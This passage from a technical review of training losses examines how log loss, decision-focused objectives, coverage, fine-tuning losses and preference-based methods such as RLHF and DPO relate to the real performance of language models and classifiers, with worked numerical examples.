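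Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this way of measuring misspecification suits language model pretraining. If even the best model in the family is far from the true distribution over whole texts, it isn't useful to guarantee that the trained model's distance is at most some multiple of the best model's.

### Training for the decision

If a model will be used to make decisions, one could choose the model whose decisions have the best results instead of the one with the lowest log loss. Researchers call this decision-focused learning, or "predict, then optimise" when a program uses each prediction to make a plan, such as a delivery route.

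Suppose a bakery loses 1 on every unsold loaf and 9 on every missed sale. Its best order is enough loaves to meet demand on 90% of days. Demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100 loaves, but the bakery models it as exponential, with density $e^{-d/s}/s$ at demand $d$, where the mean $s$ is the only parameter.

| | Maximum likelihood | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter $s$ | 50 | 39 |
| Order (loaves) | 115 | 90 |
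| Expected log loss (nats) | 4.91 | 4.94 |
| Expected cost per day | 65 | 45 |

Maximum likelihood gives the correct mean but leads to an order of more loaves than the bakery can ever sell. Training on cost gives the best possible order, even though the mean is wrong.

Training on cost loses its advantage if the exponential model is correct. It then uses only how often demand exceeds an order, while maximum likelihood uses the exact demand on every day. With a large sample, training on cost needs about 1.7 times as much data to reach the same excess cost. In 2023, Adam Elmachtoub, Henry Lam and colleagues proved a general version of this result for large samples. They showed that maximum likelihood has the lowest excess cost when the family contains the true distribution, and that the ranking can reverse when it does not.

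As with the SVM, a model trained on one set of costs can do poorly when the costs change. If an unsold loaf and a missed sale now both cost 1, the model trained on the old costs orders 27 loaves and loses 30.2 a day. The maximum-likelihood model orders 35 and loses 27.4, while the best possible order, 50, loses 25.

When a decision loss has no useful gradient, as with the 0-1 loss, engineers need a surrogate. The guarantees for surrogates in the previous section mostly assumed an unrestricted family of models. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2026) study which surrogates still work when fairness or interpretability constraints exclude the best classifier, in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*.

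Suppose a regulation requires the same yes-or-no decision for two groups, although the model may give them different scores. The large group has 90% of the people and a 60% chance of "yes". The small group has a 10% chance of "yes".

| | "Yes" for everyone | "No" for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 45% | 55% |
| Lowest log loss (nats) | 0.675 | 0.656 |
| Lowest hinge loss | 0.82 | 0.92 |

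Deciding "no" lowers log loss a lot through confident predictions about the small group, and raises it only a little on the large group, whose chances are close to even. Minimizing log loss therefore selects the decision with more errors. The two decisions differ in hinge loss by 0.10, which equals the difference in their error rates.

Kitagawa and colleagues prove that when only the classifier's decisions are restricted, the hinge loss is the only surrogate loss, up to a positive scale factor, that always leads to the best allowed classifier. If the scores must also have a particular form, even the hinge loss can fail. It still works in some cases, such as when the score must lie between −1 and 1 and never decrease as any input increases. The hinge loss ignores exact probabilities, which is an advantage here.

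### Tempered updating

A Bayesian can respond to misspecification by trusting the data less. Tempered updating does this by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Zhu and Srebro's heavier penalty multiplies the code length used to name the model by $\lambda$. Dividing their objective by $\lambda$ shows that this has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power $1/\lambda$.

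Their results show how much tempering the worst case requires. A fixed power of one half still allows an error of 27% when 20% is possible. A power of $1/\sqrt m$ is enough, but 10,000 examples then count as only 100. Describing 10,000 yes-or-no labels takes at most about 10,000 bits, so even a perfect classifier can save no more than that, and tempering reduces the saving to about 100 bits. The learner would therefore reject any classifier that takes more than about 100 bits to name. In a well-specified family, ordinary updating eventually finds the right classifier anyway, so tempering only delays learning.

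Milder tempering may be enough for less extreme problems. In 2017 Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen tested linear regression on simulated data whose noise varied between examples, while the model assumed constant noise. Ordinary Bayesian learning gave too much weight to complex models. They chose the tempering power by testing how well the tempered posterior predicted each new example from the earlier ones, which largely fixed the predictions.

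### Predictions from outside the family

A learner can also average the predictions of many models, which often gives a distribution that no single model in the family can produce. Learning theorists call this improper learning. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Marsden, Duchi and Valiant, 2021) compares it with methods that must predict from inside the family.

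Regret is a learner's total loss minus that of the best single member of the family. If the true distribution differs from the family by up to $\gamma$ in total variation, a learner that always predicts with a single member of the family can have regret that grows like $\sqrt{\gamma n}$ over $n$ examples. This applies to logistic regression when the allowed weights and inputs are large enough for very confident predictions. Averaging the members' predictions, with weights updated as in the earlier mixture of 1,000 models, keeps regret to about $d\log n$ for $d$ parameters, whatever the true distribution. With ten parameters, 100 million examples and a $\gamma$ of 1%, these expressions give 1,000 for the single-member learner and 184 for averaging, ignoring constants.

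The improvement in log loss need not carry over to decisions. Grünwald and Langford describe a case with three classifiers. On each example, one classifier, chosen at random, is right, and the other two share an answer that is right half the time. Each classifier is therefore wrong on one third of examples, and the best log loss for any one of them is 0.918 bits.

The mixture with the lowest log loss gives each classifier a third of the weight and assigns probability one to each classifier's answer. Half the time all three agree, and the mixture gives the correct answer a probability of one. The rest of the time, two wrong classifiers outvote the right one, and the correct answer gets a probability of one third. The average log loss falls to 0.792 bits, but the error rate rises from one third to one half.

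Averaging also makes less lasting difference than the gap in regret might suggest. Marsden and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the average converges to the member of the family with the lowest log loss as the data grow. Averaging protects the learner before it converges, but if that member leads to poor decisions, as the modest model did, the average eventually will too.

### Larger families

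A richer family can remove the problem. In Rohatgi and colleagues' bound for well-specified families, errors do not compound, and adding one adjustable number to the overconfident model was enough to make it the better choice. In Grünwald and Langford's setting, the family could include every possible classifier and every pattern of noise. Decision trees do something similar when each leaf has its own error rate. But the resulting family is much larger and may need far more data.

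Enlarging a family cannot raise its lowest expected log loss, but the error rate of the selected model can rise before it falls. In the example with three classifiers, allowing mixtures raised the error rate to one half. A still larger family could include the rule "if the three disagree, choose the answer that only one of them gives", which is always right and would bring both the log loss and the error rate to zero.

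Measurements are needed to determine whether current language models are large enough to escape these problems. Some families also have to stay small. A regulator may require a simple rule, or a company may train a small model to imitate a large one because the small one is cheaper to run. A company training such an imitation has access to the large model's probabilities, so it can use them to remove the extreme ratios that make log loss fail most badly.

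## Does a lower loss make a better language model?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often follows. Most users want correct answers and working programs, so a lower pretraining loss matters to them only if it leads to them.

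### Loss and benchmark scores

Among models that differ a lot, the one with the lower loss is usually more capable. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how much about 30 public models could compress recent text, code and mathematics, which is another way of measuring their log loss. In each area, compressed size correlated at about −0.95 with the average score on related benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

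*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported that pretraining loss predicts benchmark scores regardless of the size of the model or its training set. But on some tasks, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for such jumps. Suppose an answer needs 50 correct tokens in a row, each with the same independent chance of being right. The whole answer is right 0.5% of the time if that chance is 90%, 7.7% if it is 95%, and 61% if it is 99%. This cannot be the full explanation, because the 2024 paper also found thresholds with measures that give partial credit.

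*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that the link between loss and ability still held when training data was limited. Its models, which differed in size and in the method used to stretch the data, all fell on one curve of benchmark score against validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training). Half of this evidence is weaker because it compares one log loss with another. Small models barely score on hard tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), so for these the paper measured the log loss of the correct answer instead. The other half used ordinary accuracy on five language tests.

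*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) is a stricter test, because its researchers chose their training recipes by validation loss and did not look at benchmarks until the end. The models trained with lower-loss recipes also made fewer mistakes on three benchmarks of science and common sense.

### Models with similar losses and different abilities

Loss is a less reliable guide to which model is better when the losses are close. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Some models with similar pretraining losses performed differently on later tasks, and in three of the five groups, the model with the lower loss sometimes did worse. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) found the same mismatch when comparing two network designs. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation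 for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), seven ways of altering the training text all improved average accuracy, but ranking them by accuracy gave a slightly different order from ranking them by loss. Its benchmark scores were too noisy to separate similar methods, so some apparent exceptions may be due to chance.

Real exceptions are possible because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any one ability. If mathematics makes up 1% of the tokens in a collection, cutting the loss on those tokens from 1 nat to 0.5 nats per token lowers the average by only 0.005 nats.

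Unlike 0-1 loss, log loss also doesn't depend on how the correct token ranks against the others. A correct token with a probability of 28% has the same log loss whether or not some wrong token is more likely. Yue and colleagues measured how often the correct token was among the top $k$ in 24 models from four families. For $k$ up to about 100, the negative logarithm of this frequency fell as a power of model size ($R^2$ of about 0.99). For $k=1$, the exponent was close to the one for cross-entropy. Ranking and loss therefore improve together as models grow, although the model with the lower loss in a particular pair can still rank correct tokens worse.

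### The coverage principle

A larger disagreement arises when a model can try many times. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates $N$ answers and a checker, such as a set of tests for code, picks the best. The model then needs to give good answers enough probability that at least one is likely to appear among the $N$. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this property coverage and argues that it explains how pretraining prepares a model for later stages.

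Let $p$ be the distribution of responses in the data and $q$ the model. A response is uncovered at level $N$ if the model gives it at most $1/N$ of its true probability, and the uncovered share is

$$U_N=\Pr_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

If a correct answer has a probability of 50% in the data and 0.05% under the model, it is 1,000 times as likely in the data as under the model. The model then has a 0.5% chance of producing the answer at least once in 10 attempts, and a 99.3% chance in 10,000 attempts.

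Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N succeeds when the uncovered share is small. If the share $U_M$ of a good reference model's responses that are uncovered at level $M$ is at most half, then best-of-N with $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ attempts has a success rate within $U_M+\varepsilon$ of the reference model's. With $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, that takes 921 attempts.

They also prove that coverage is necessary if the model has to handle any task. If a task's only correct answers are those uncovered at level $2N$, the model produces a correct answer at most $1/(2N)$ as often as the reference does. The chance that at least one of the model's $N$ attempts succeeds is therefore at most half the chance that a single attempt by the reference does.

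Reinforcement learning also needs coverage, since it cannot reward an answer that the model never produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which it failed without coverage, but they leave open how much it needs.

Cross-entropy gives only a weak guarantee of coverage. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(p/q)$, while the uncovered share is the chance that this logarithm is at least $\ln N$. The two are related by

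$$U_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln N-1+1/N}$$

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a text of 500 tokens. With $N=1{,}000$, the bound allows up to 85% of responses to be uncovered, and guaranteeing that at most 10% are uncovered would take about $10^{22}$ attempts. At the same divergence per token, the bound is weaker for longer texts.

Coverage can nevertheless become good while the KL divergence is still very large. Suppose an event has a one in a thousand chance of occurring and the training data contain 500 examples. The event has a 61% chance of never appearing in the data. If it doesn't appear, counting gives it zero probability and the KL divergence is infinite, but the uncovered share is only 0.1% for any $N$.

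The general argument uses a special feature of the logarithm. Suppose a share $c$ of responses is uncovered at level $N$. Among $n$ training examples, about $cn$ will be of this kind, and each one costs the model at least $\ln N$ nats compared with the true distribution. The model can have the lowest training loss only if it makes up $cn\ln N$ nats on the other examples by luck. Because $q$ is normalised, the average of $q/p$ over data from $p$ is at most one, and it follows that the chance of gaining more than $cn+t$ nats there is at most $e^{-t}$. Apart from that small chance, the model can win only if

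$$c\le\frac{t}{n(\ln N-1)}$$

For a family of $K$ models, $t$ has to be about $\ln K$ plus a safety margin. The full theorem adds a term for faults too rare to appear reliably in the sample.

The length of the text does not appear in this bound. By contrast, Chen, Huang and colleagues construct simple next-token models whose KL divergence grows in proportion to length. The earlier bound on Hellinger distance for well-specified families does not include length either, but it does not improve as $N$ grows. The new theorem also assumes a well-specified family, and it applies to the model with the lowest training loss, which real training may not find.

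### Experiments with paths through a graph

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers that had to find paths through a graph. In one experiment, the correct path followed one rule in 90% of problems and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Telling the two kinds apart required a calculation too hard for the network to learn. A simplified version, in which the network chooses between two candidate paths, shows the conflict:

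| | Even split between the paths | 90% on the commoner path |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Correct in one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Correct at least once in eight attempts | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| Uncovered share at $N=8$ | 0% | 10% |

A network that cannot distinguish the problems minimises its log loss with the 90% forecast, which is also calibrated. But someone with eight attempts should prefer the even split. In the experiment, the KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, while the uncovered share fell and then rose again. Every training step used new examples, so memorising old ones cannot explain the result.

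In another experiment with paths of different lengths, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, but the uncovered share did not. In 5% of the problems, half of the layers contained a choice the network could not learn. If the network guesses evenly, these choices add 0.14 nats to the divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24, but the affected problems remain 5% of the total.

### Choosing checkpoints for coverage

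Engineers save many checkpoints (copies of a model at different stages of training) and often keep the one with the lowest validation loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues propose a tournament instead. It compares each checkpoint with every other one and measures the share of held-out examples to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability. A checkpoint's worst result is the highest of these shares, and the tournament picks the checkpoint whose worst result is lowest.

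In the simplified example with $N=4$, the even split gives the rarer path 50% and its rival gives it 10%, so the rival loses on 10% of examples. The rival's largest advantage is 90% to 50%, a ratio of 1.8, so the even split loses on no examples and wins the tournament. Like the pairwise tests for misspecified families, the method can work even if no candidate is correct. In the graph experiment, it found checkpoints that performed better over many attempts than those with the lowest KL divergence.

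They also propose three changes to training or generation, with proofs for simple next-token models that have fixed features:

- Divide each training update by the size of its gradient, plus a constant. Without this, some prompts need such small steps that learning on others is slow, and the uncovered share can grow with length.
- When a larger model's probabilities are available, stop learning from a text once the divergence between the two models has added up to $\ln N$.
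- During generation, take a small training step after each token to make that token more likely, and restore the original parameters at the end of the text.

None of these experiments used natural language, so it is unclear how much the proposals would help a large model.

### Fine-tuning and improbable tokens

Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned a great deal, which may change which loss works best. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares losses on 8 models and 27 benchmarks. Its family of losses is $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$, where $p$ is now the probability the model gives to the next token of the example answer. The loss approaches $-\ln p$ as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and equals $1-p$ at $\alpha=1$.

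By Bridle's rule, the slope of $-\ln p$ with respect to the correct token's score is $-(1-p)$. Since a small change in $p$ equals $p$ times the change in $\ln p$, the slope of $-p$ is $-p(1-p)$:

| Probability of the correct token | Slope of $-\ln p$ | Slope of $-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.99 | −0.0099 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 90% | −0.10 | −0.09 |

The two losses treat likely tokens in almost the same way, but $-p$ gives almost no weight to unlikely ones. $-p$ is also not a proper scoring rule, as the earlier example of forecasting certain sun showed, so a model trained on it no longer estimates the distribution of the answers.

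Whether that helps depends on what the model had already learned. The last three columns of this table are average scores out of 100. The puzzles use "figfonts", letters drawn with keyboard characters, which hardly appeared in the pretraining data.

| Task and model | Average probability of training tokens before fine-tuning | Score before fine-tuning | After $-\ln p$ | After $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
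| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, the correct tokens start at about 1%, where $-p$ has a hundredth of the slope of log loss, so the model makes little progress in training. In mathematics, an improbable token is more often a mistake in the example or one of several good ways to write the same step, and forcing the model to copy it can hurt more than it helps. A variant of log loss that skipped tokens below 20% scored 38.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, better than $-p$. This suggests that the problem comes from the improbable tokens rather than from how the logarithm treats the rest.

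The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues changed only the size of the model. In general instruction tuning, log loss worked better than $-p$ with 3 billion parameters but worse with 14 billion. It also worked better for languages with little training data, but worse for programming. Their theorem reproduces the reversal, but it covers only the very start of training in a simplified setting.

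### Replications and criticism

Other researchers have confirmed the gain in mathematics but not the simple rule about strong and weak models. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, repeated the comparison with $-p$ and more training data sets:

| Model and training data | $-\ln p$ | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 23.9 | 37.3 |
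| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1 | 40.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, OpenR1 | 19.7 | 39.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medicine | 47.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 40.4 | 47.4 |

The same strong mathematical model did better when trained with $-p$ on one set of example solutions and with log loss on another, so the quality and style of the examples must matter as well as the model's knowledge. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in an artificial setting. Weighting tokens by their probability helped when there was too little data for its difficulty, but it limited how well the model could fit very complex data.

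Xie and colleagues describe each loss by the distribution it pulls the model towards. With log loss, the target for the observed token is always 100%. With $-p$, the target is $2p-p^2$, so an observed token with probability 1% is pulled towards only 1.99%. Each step of $-p$ training is therefore equivalent to a step of cross-entropy training towards some target. But this target moves with the model instead of coming from the data, so $-p$ training is not a form of density estimation.

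Their own method also gives the observed token a weight of $p$, but it fills the rest of the target with a blend of the model's predictions and a teacher model's. It had the best average in all ten settings, including 49.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OpenR1. Unlike the plain losses, it uses extra information from the teacher, though ordinary training on the teacher's probabilities scored lower each time.

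*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) criticises the loss $-p$ for reinforcing itself. A likely token gets a large weight, which makes the token likelier and increases its weight again, while unlikely tokens lose influence. *PriFT* instead multiplies the log loss by weights taken from a frozen copy of the original model.

Suppose the examples use one wording 60% of the time and another 40%, and the original model gives them 80% and 20%. Training with log loss leads to 60% and 40%, and training with $-p$ leads to 100% and 0%. With the frozen weights, the best probabilities are proportional to $0.6\times0.8$ and $0.4\times0.2$, or 86% and 14%. The less common wording keeps some probability, which matters when a program can try several times. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replacing moving weights with frozen ones raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by 14.76 percentage points.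 The frozen copy had to be the original model, because even a little fine-tuning made its weights less useful.

### Overconfidence and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning on ordinary log loss can also reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, trained Llama-3-8B to answer 12,000 mathematics problems without showing its working, and tested it on 500 others. This table gives the share of test problems solved at least once:

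| Passes through the training data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

After fine-tuning, the model solved more problems when given one attempt but fewer when given many. This cannot happen on a single problem, because a higher chance of success on one attempt always means a higher chance over several, but it can happen across a set of problems. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second. It solves half of them however many attempts it gets. Another model, with a 10% chance of solving each problem per attempt, solves fewer on average with one attempt but more with seven, and 99% with 44. The fine-tuned model became more like the first model, confident in a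 single answer that was usually wrong.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose training on the number of attempts that users will make:

$$-\ln\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$$

This loss is still a negative log-likelihood, but of the event that at least one of $N$ independent attempts gives the example answer. Its slope is that of the log loss times a factor that shrinks as $p$, the model's probability of giving that answer in one attempt, rises. For $N=256$, the factor is 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01%, 0.21 when $p$ is 1%, and 0.00003 when $p$ is 5%. Training therefore barely raises an answer's probability any further soon after the answer becomes likely to appear among 256 attempts.

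The gain was smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. After five passes, the model trained with ordinary log loss solved 60.9% of problems within 64 attempts, and the model trained with an approximate version of the new loss solved 64.3%. With one attempt, the log-loss model did better, solving 9.9% compared with 7.8%. In computer-checked theorem proving, a version of the new loss that limits confidence at each step raised success on the MiniF2F test from 37.4% to at most 39.5%. Pooling the attempts of five models trained with different limits gave 43.6%, while the ordinary model reached 39.5% with the same total number of attempts.

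Training repeatedly on a small data set causes some of this overconfidence, as it did for the image classifiers described earlier, and stopping sooner would reduce it. But stopping sooner would not remove the conflict in the graph experiment, where even calibrated probabilities did worse over eight attempts than an even split.

Repeated passes over the training data can damage a model even as they lower its training loss. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for either 2 or 32 passes. The longer training cut the training loss from 0.111 to 0.002, but success with one attempt rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%. The gain from allowing several attempts fell from 15.3 to 11.2 percentage points, and later reinforcement learning improved the model less. Averaging the 32-pass model's parameters with those of the original model and resetting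 a few of its neurons restored much of the lost improvement.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also found that fine-tuning often raised the probabilities models gave to their outputs while the quality of those outputs fell. But the effect on the final system can be small. *SED-SFT* (2026) tested a fine-tuning loss that encourages varied answers. Training with this loss gave a slightly lower average score on mathematics than cross-entropy before reinforcement learning (42.3 against 43.3), but a slightly higher one afterwards (57.2 against 56.0).

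## Can learning from rewards and preferences be written as likelihood?

Training on negative log-likelihood needs examples of what a model should produce, and reinforcement learning often has none. The model gives an answer or takes an action, and a checker, a game or a person returns a number called the reward, which is higher for better results. If a program answers "17" and receives a reward of zero, it learns that 17 is wrong but not which number is right. The standard aim is to maximise the expected reward,

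$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]=\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The answers in this average come from the model $q$ itself, so the reward supplies no samples from a distribution that the model could estimate.

Maximising reward does not generally produce calibrated probabilities either. A reward of 1 for each right answer favours always giving the likeliest one, just as the improper loss described earlier favoured a forecast of certain sun. *SanSi* (2026) corrects this by subtracting from each reward the probability that the model gave to its answer. If $p$ is the true distribution, the expected update then follows the slope of

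$$-\tfrac12\sum_y\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)^2$$

which is half the excess Brier loss with its sign reversed. In three training runs, this reward gave about the same accuracy as supervised training (71.6% to 71.7%, compared with 71.3% to 72.6%) and slightly better calibration each time. A reward can therefore train a density estimate if someone designs it as a proper scoring rule, but most rewards measure something else, such as whether a program runs.

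### Rewards with a KL penalty

Engineers often start with a pretrained model $q_0$ and penalise the new model for moving away from it. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this is the same as fitting a particular distribution:

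$$p^*(y)=\frac{q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, takes two steps. Solving this equation for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{q_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Putting that into the objective cancels $q_0$ and leaves

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$, the model with the highest penalised reward is the one with the smallest divergence from $p^*$. This is Grünwald's entropification again, with the reward as a negative loss and the starting model as an extra factor. The reward indicates how likely one answer should be relative to another, which partly makes up for the missing samples.

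*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes between two divergences. The penalty measures how far the model is from the starting model, while training as a whole minimises how far it is from $p^*$. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B. The starting model gives A a probability of 20%, A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The target $p^*$ multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or 7.39, which raises its probability to 65%. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the probability would be 99.98%, and it approaches 100% as $\beta$ approaches zero.

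Minimising NLL minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\,q)$, with the data distribution first. Penalised reward minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, with the model first, which researchers call the reverse KL divergence. For the 65% target, the two compare as follows:

| Model's probability for A | Divergence minimised by NLL (nats) | Reverse KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 1.05 |
| 1% | 2.34 | 0.98 |
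| 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.43 |

Both divergences are zero at the same point, so a flexible model with perfect training would reach 65% with either. A model that cannot match the target behaves differently under each. NLL is mass-covering, meaning that it pushes the model to give some probability to every answer the target does. The reverse divergence puts only a finite penalty on dropping a good answer, but it heavily penalizes giving probability to answers that the target almost rules out.

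The two methods also train on different samples. With NLL, 65% of the training examples would be A, whatever probability the model currently gives it. With rewards, a model that gives A a probability of 1% has to produce A before it can learn that A is better, and 85% of batches of 16 answers would not contain A.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as a Bayesian posterior. The starting model is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the likelihood of observing that the answer is "optimal". But nobody makes this observation, and the engineer chooses the reward and $\beta$, so the likelihood expresses a goal rather than evidence about the world.

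### Preferences between two answers

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, and their choices are real observations with a likelihood. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the chance that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

If $y_1$ scores 2 points higher than $y_2$, the predicted probability that the person chooses $y_1$ is 88%. The log loss is then 0.13 nats if they choose $y_1$ and 2.13 if they choose $y_2$. Engineers train a network, called a reward model, to compute these scores by minimising the NLL of recorded choices. They then use its scores as the reward for training a language model, usually with a KL penalty. This two-stage method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

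Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It takes the score from the language model itself, using the rearranged equation $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels from the difference between their scores. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other, the log loss is

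$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=\beta\ln\frac{q(y^+)}{q_0(y^+)}-\beta\ln\frac{q(y^-)}{q_0(y^-)}$$

Suppose people prefer A to B in 88% of comparisons, $\beta$ is 1, and the starting model again gives A a probability of 20%. DPO then raises A's probability to 65%, as before. The model fits the preferences perfectly even though 65% is not 88%, because DPO maximizes the likelihood of people's choices between the answers, not the likelihood of the answers themselves.

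Adding 10 to the scores of both answers doesn't change the loss, so we can't tell from comparisons whether both answers are bad. The loss also doesn't control the probability of answers that nobody compared. Suppose a good answer and a bad one both start at 2%, and training with a $\beta$ of 1 lowers them to 1% and 0.1%. The log loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10 nats even though the good answer has become half as likely, and the probability that the two answers lost goes to other answers.

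The Bradley–Terry model can also be misspecified. If three equal groups of people rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues warn in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that pooling different raters' views often produces such cycles.

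### Why a separate reward model can still help

If DPO and RLHF both fit the same choices by likelihood, RLHF's extra steps seem wasteful. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same language model if training is perfect and the reward model can express exactly the same scores as the language model. If the objective includes a starting model, the best solution must also lie within the family of language models being trained. Passing the data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences, and neither that step nor sampling new answers can add any.

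Their experiments nevertheless favoured the longer route. They trained Pythia language models to summarise posts, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser for both routes. For the longer one, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the final models' summaries and preferred those from the longer route. The advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of preference data.

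They tested several explanations for the advantage. Training on nearly three times as many prompts barely improved the results, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the computation easier. The advantage persisted when all the preference data came from one model, so it did not depend on the reward model being trained on more varied data.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. Judging a path through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, a reward model can learn the simple rule for judging first. Reinforcement learning then searches only among language models that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all language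 models.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. It shrank to about one percentage point when the summaries were only two words long, and disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a human summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing that summary. These results support the explanation but do not settle it, because the tests also changed other features of the task and all used small models for summarisation. They do show that two methods with the same ideal likelihood solution can give different results from limited data.

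### Success as a likelihood

For mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, treat success as the observed event. Let $p$ be the chance that the model answers a question correctly. It is the sum of the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that ends in a correct answer, so the reasoning is a hidden variable, like the group in clustering. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of $p$ over the questions, whereas maximum likelihood would maximise the average of $\ln p$.

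The two are related by a series:

$$\ln p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail. The first term is $-(1-p)$, so maximising it is the same as maximising $p$. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore keeps only the first term. When $p$ is 50%, this term accounts for 0.50 of the 0.69 nats of log loss, but when $p$ is 1%, it accounts for only 0.99 of 4.61.

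Keeping the first $T$ terms gives a family of objectives between the two. The slope of each objective is the slope of $p$ times a weight:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

The weight determines how much each question influences training. The table includes GRPO, a widely used method that divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards.

| Objective | Weight at $p=0.01$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ |
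|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2 |
| First 16 terms | 14.9 | 2.0 |
| First 128 terms | 72.4 | 2.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 2 |

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, had similarly worked out that GRPO approximately maximises $\arcsin\sqrt p$ and that training on a model's own correct answers approximately maximises $\ln p$.

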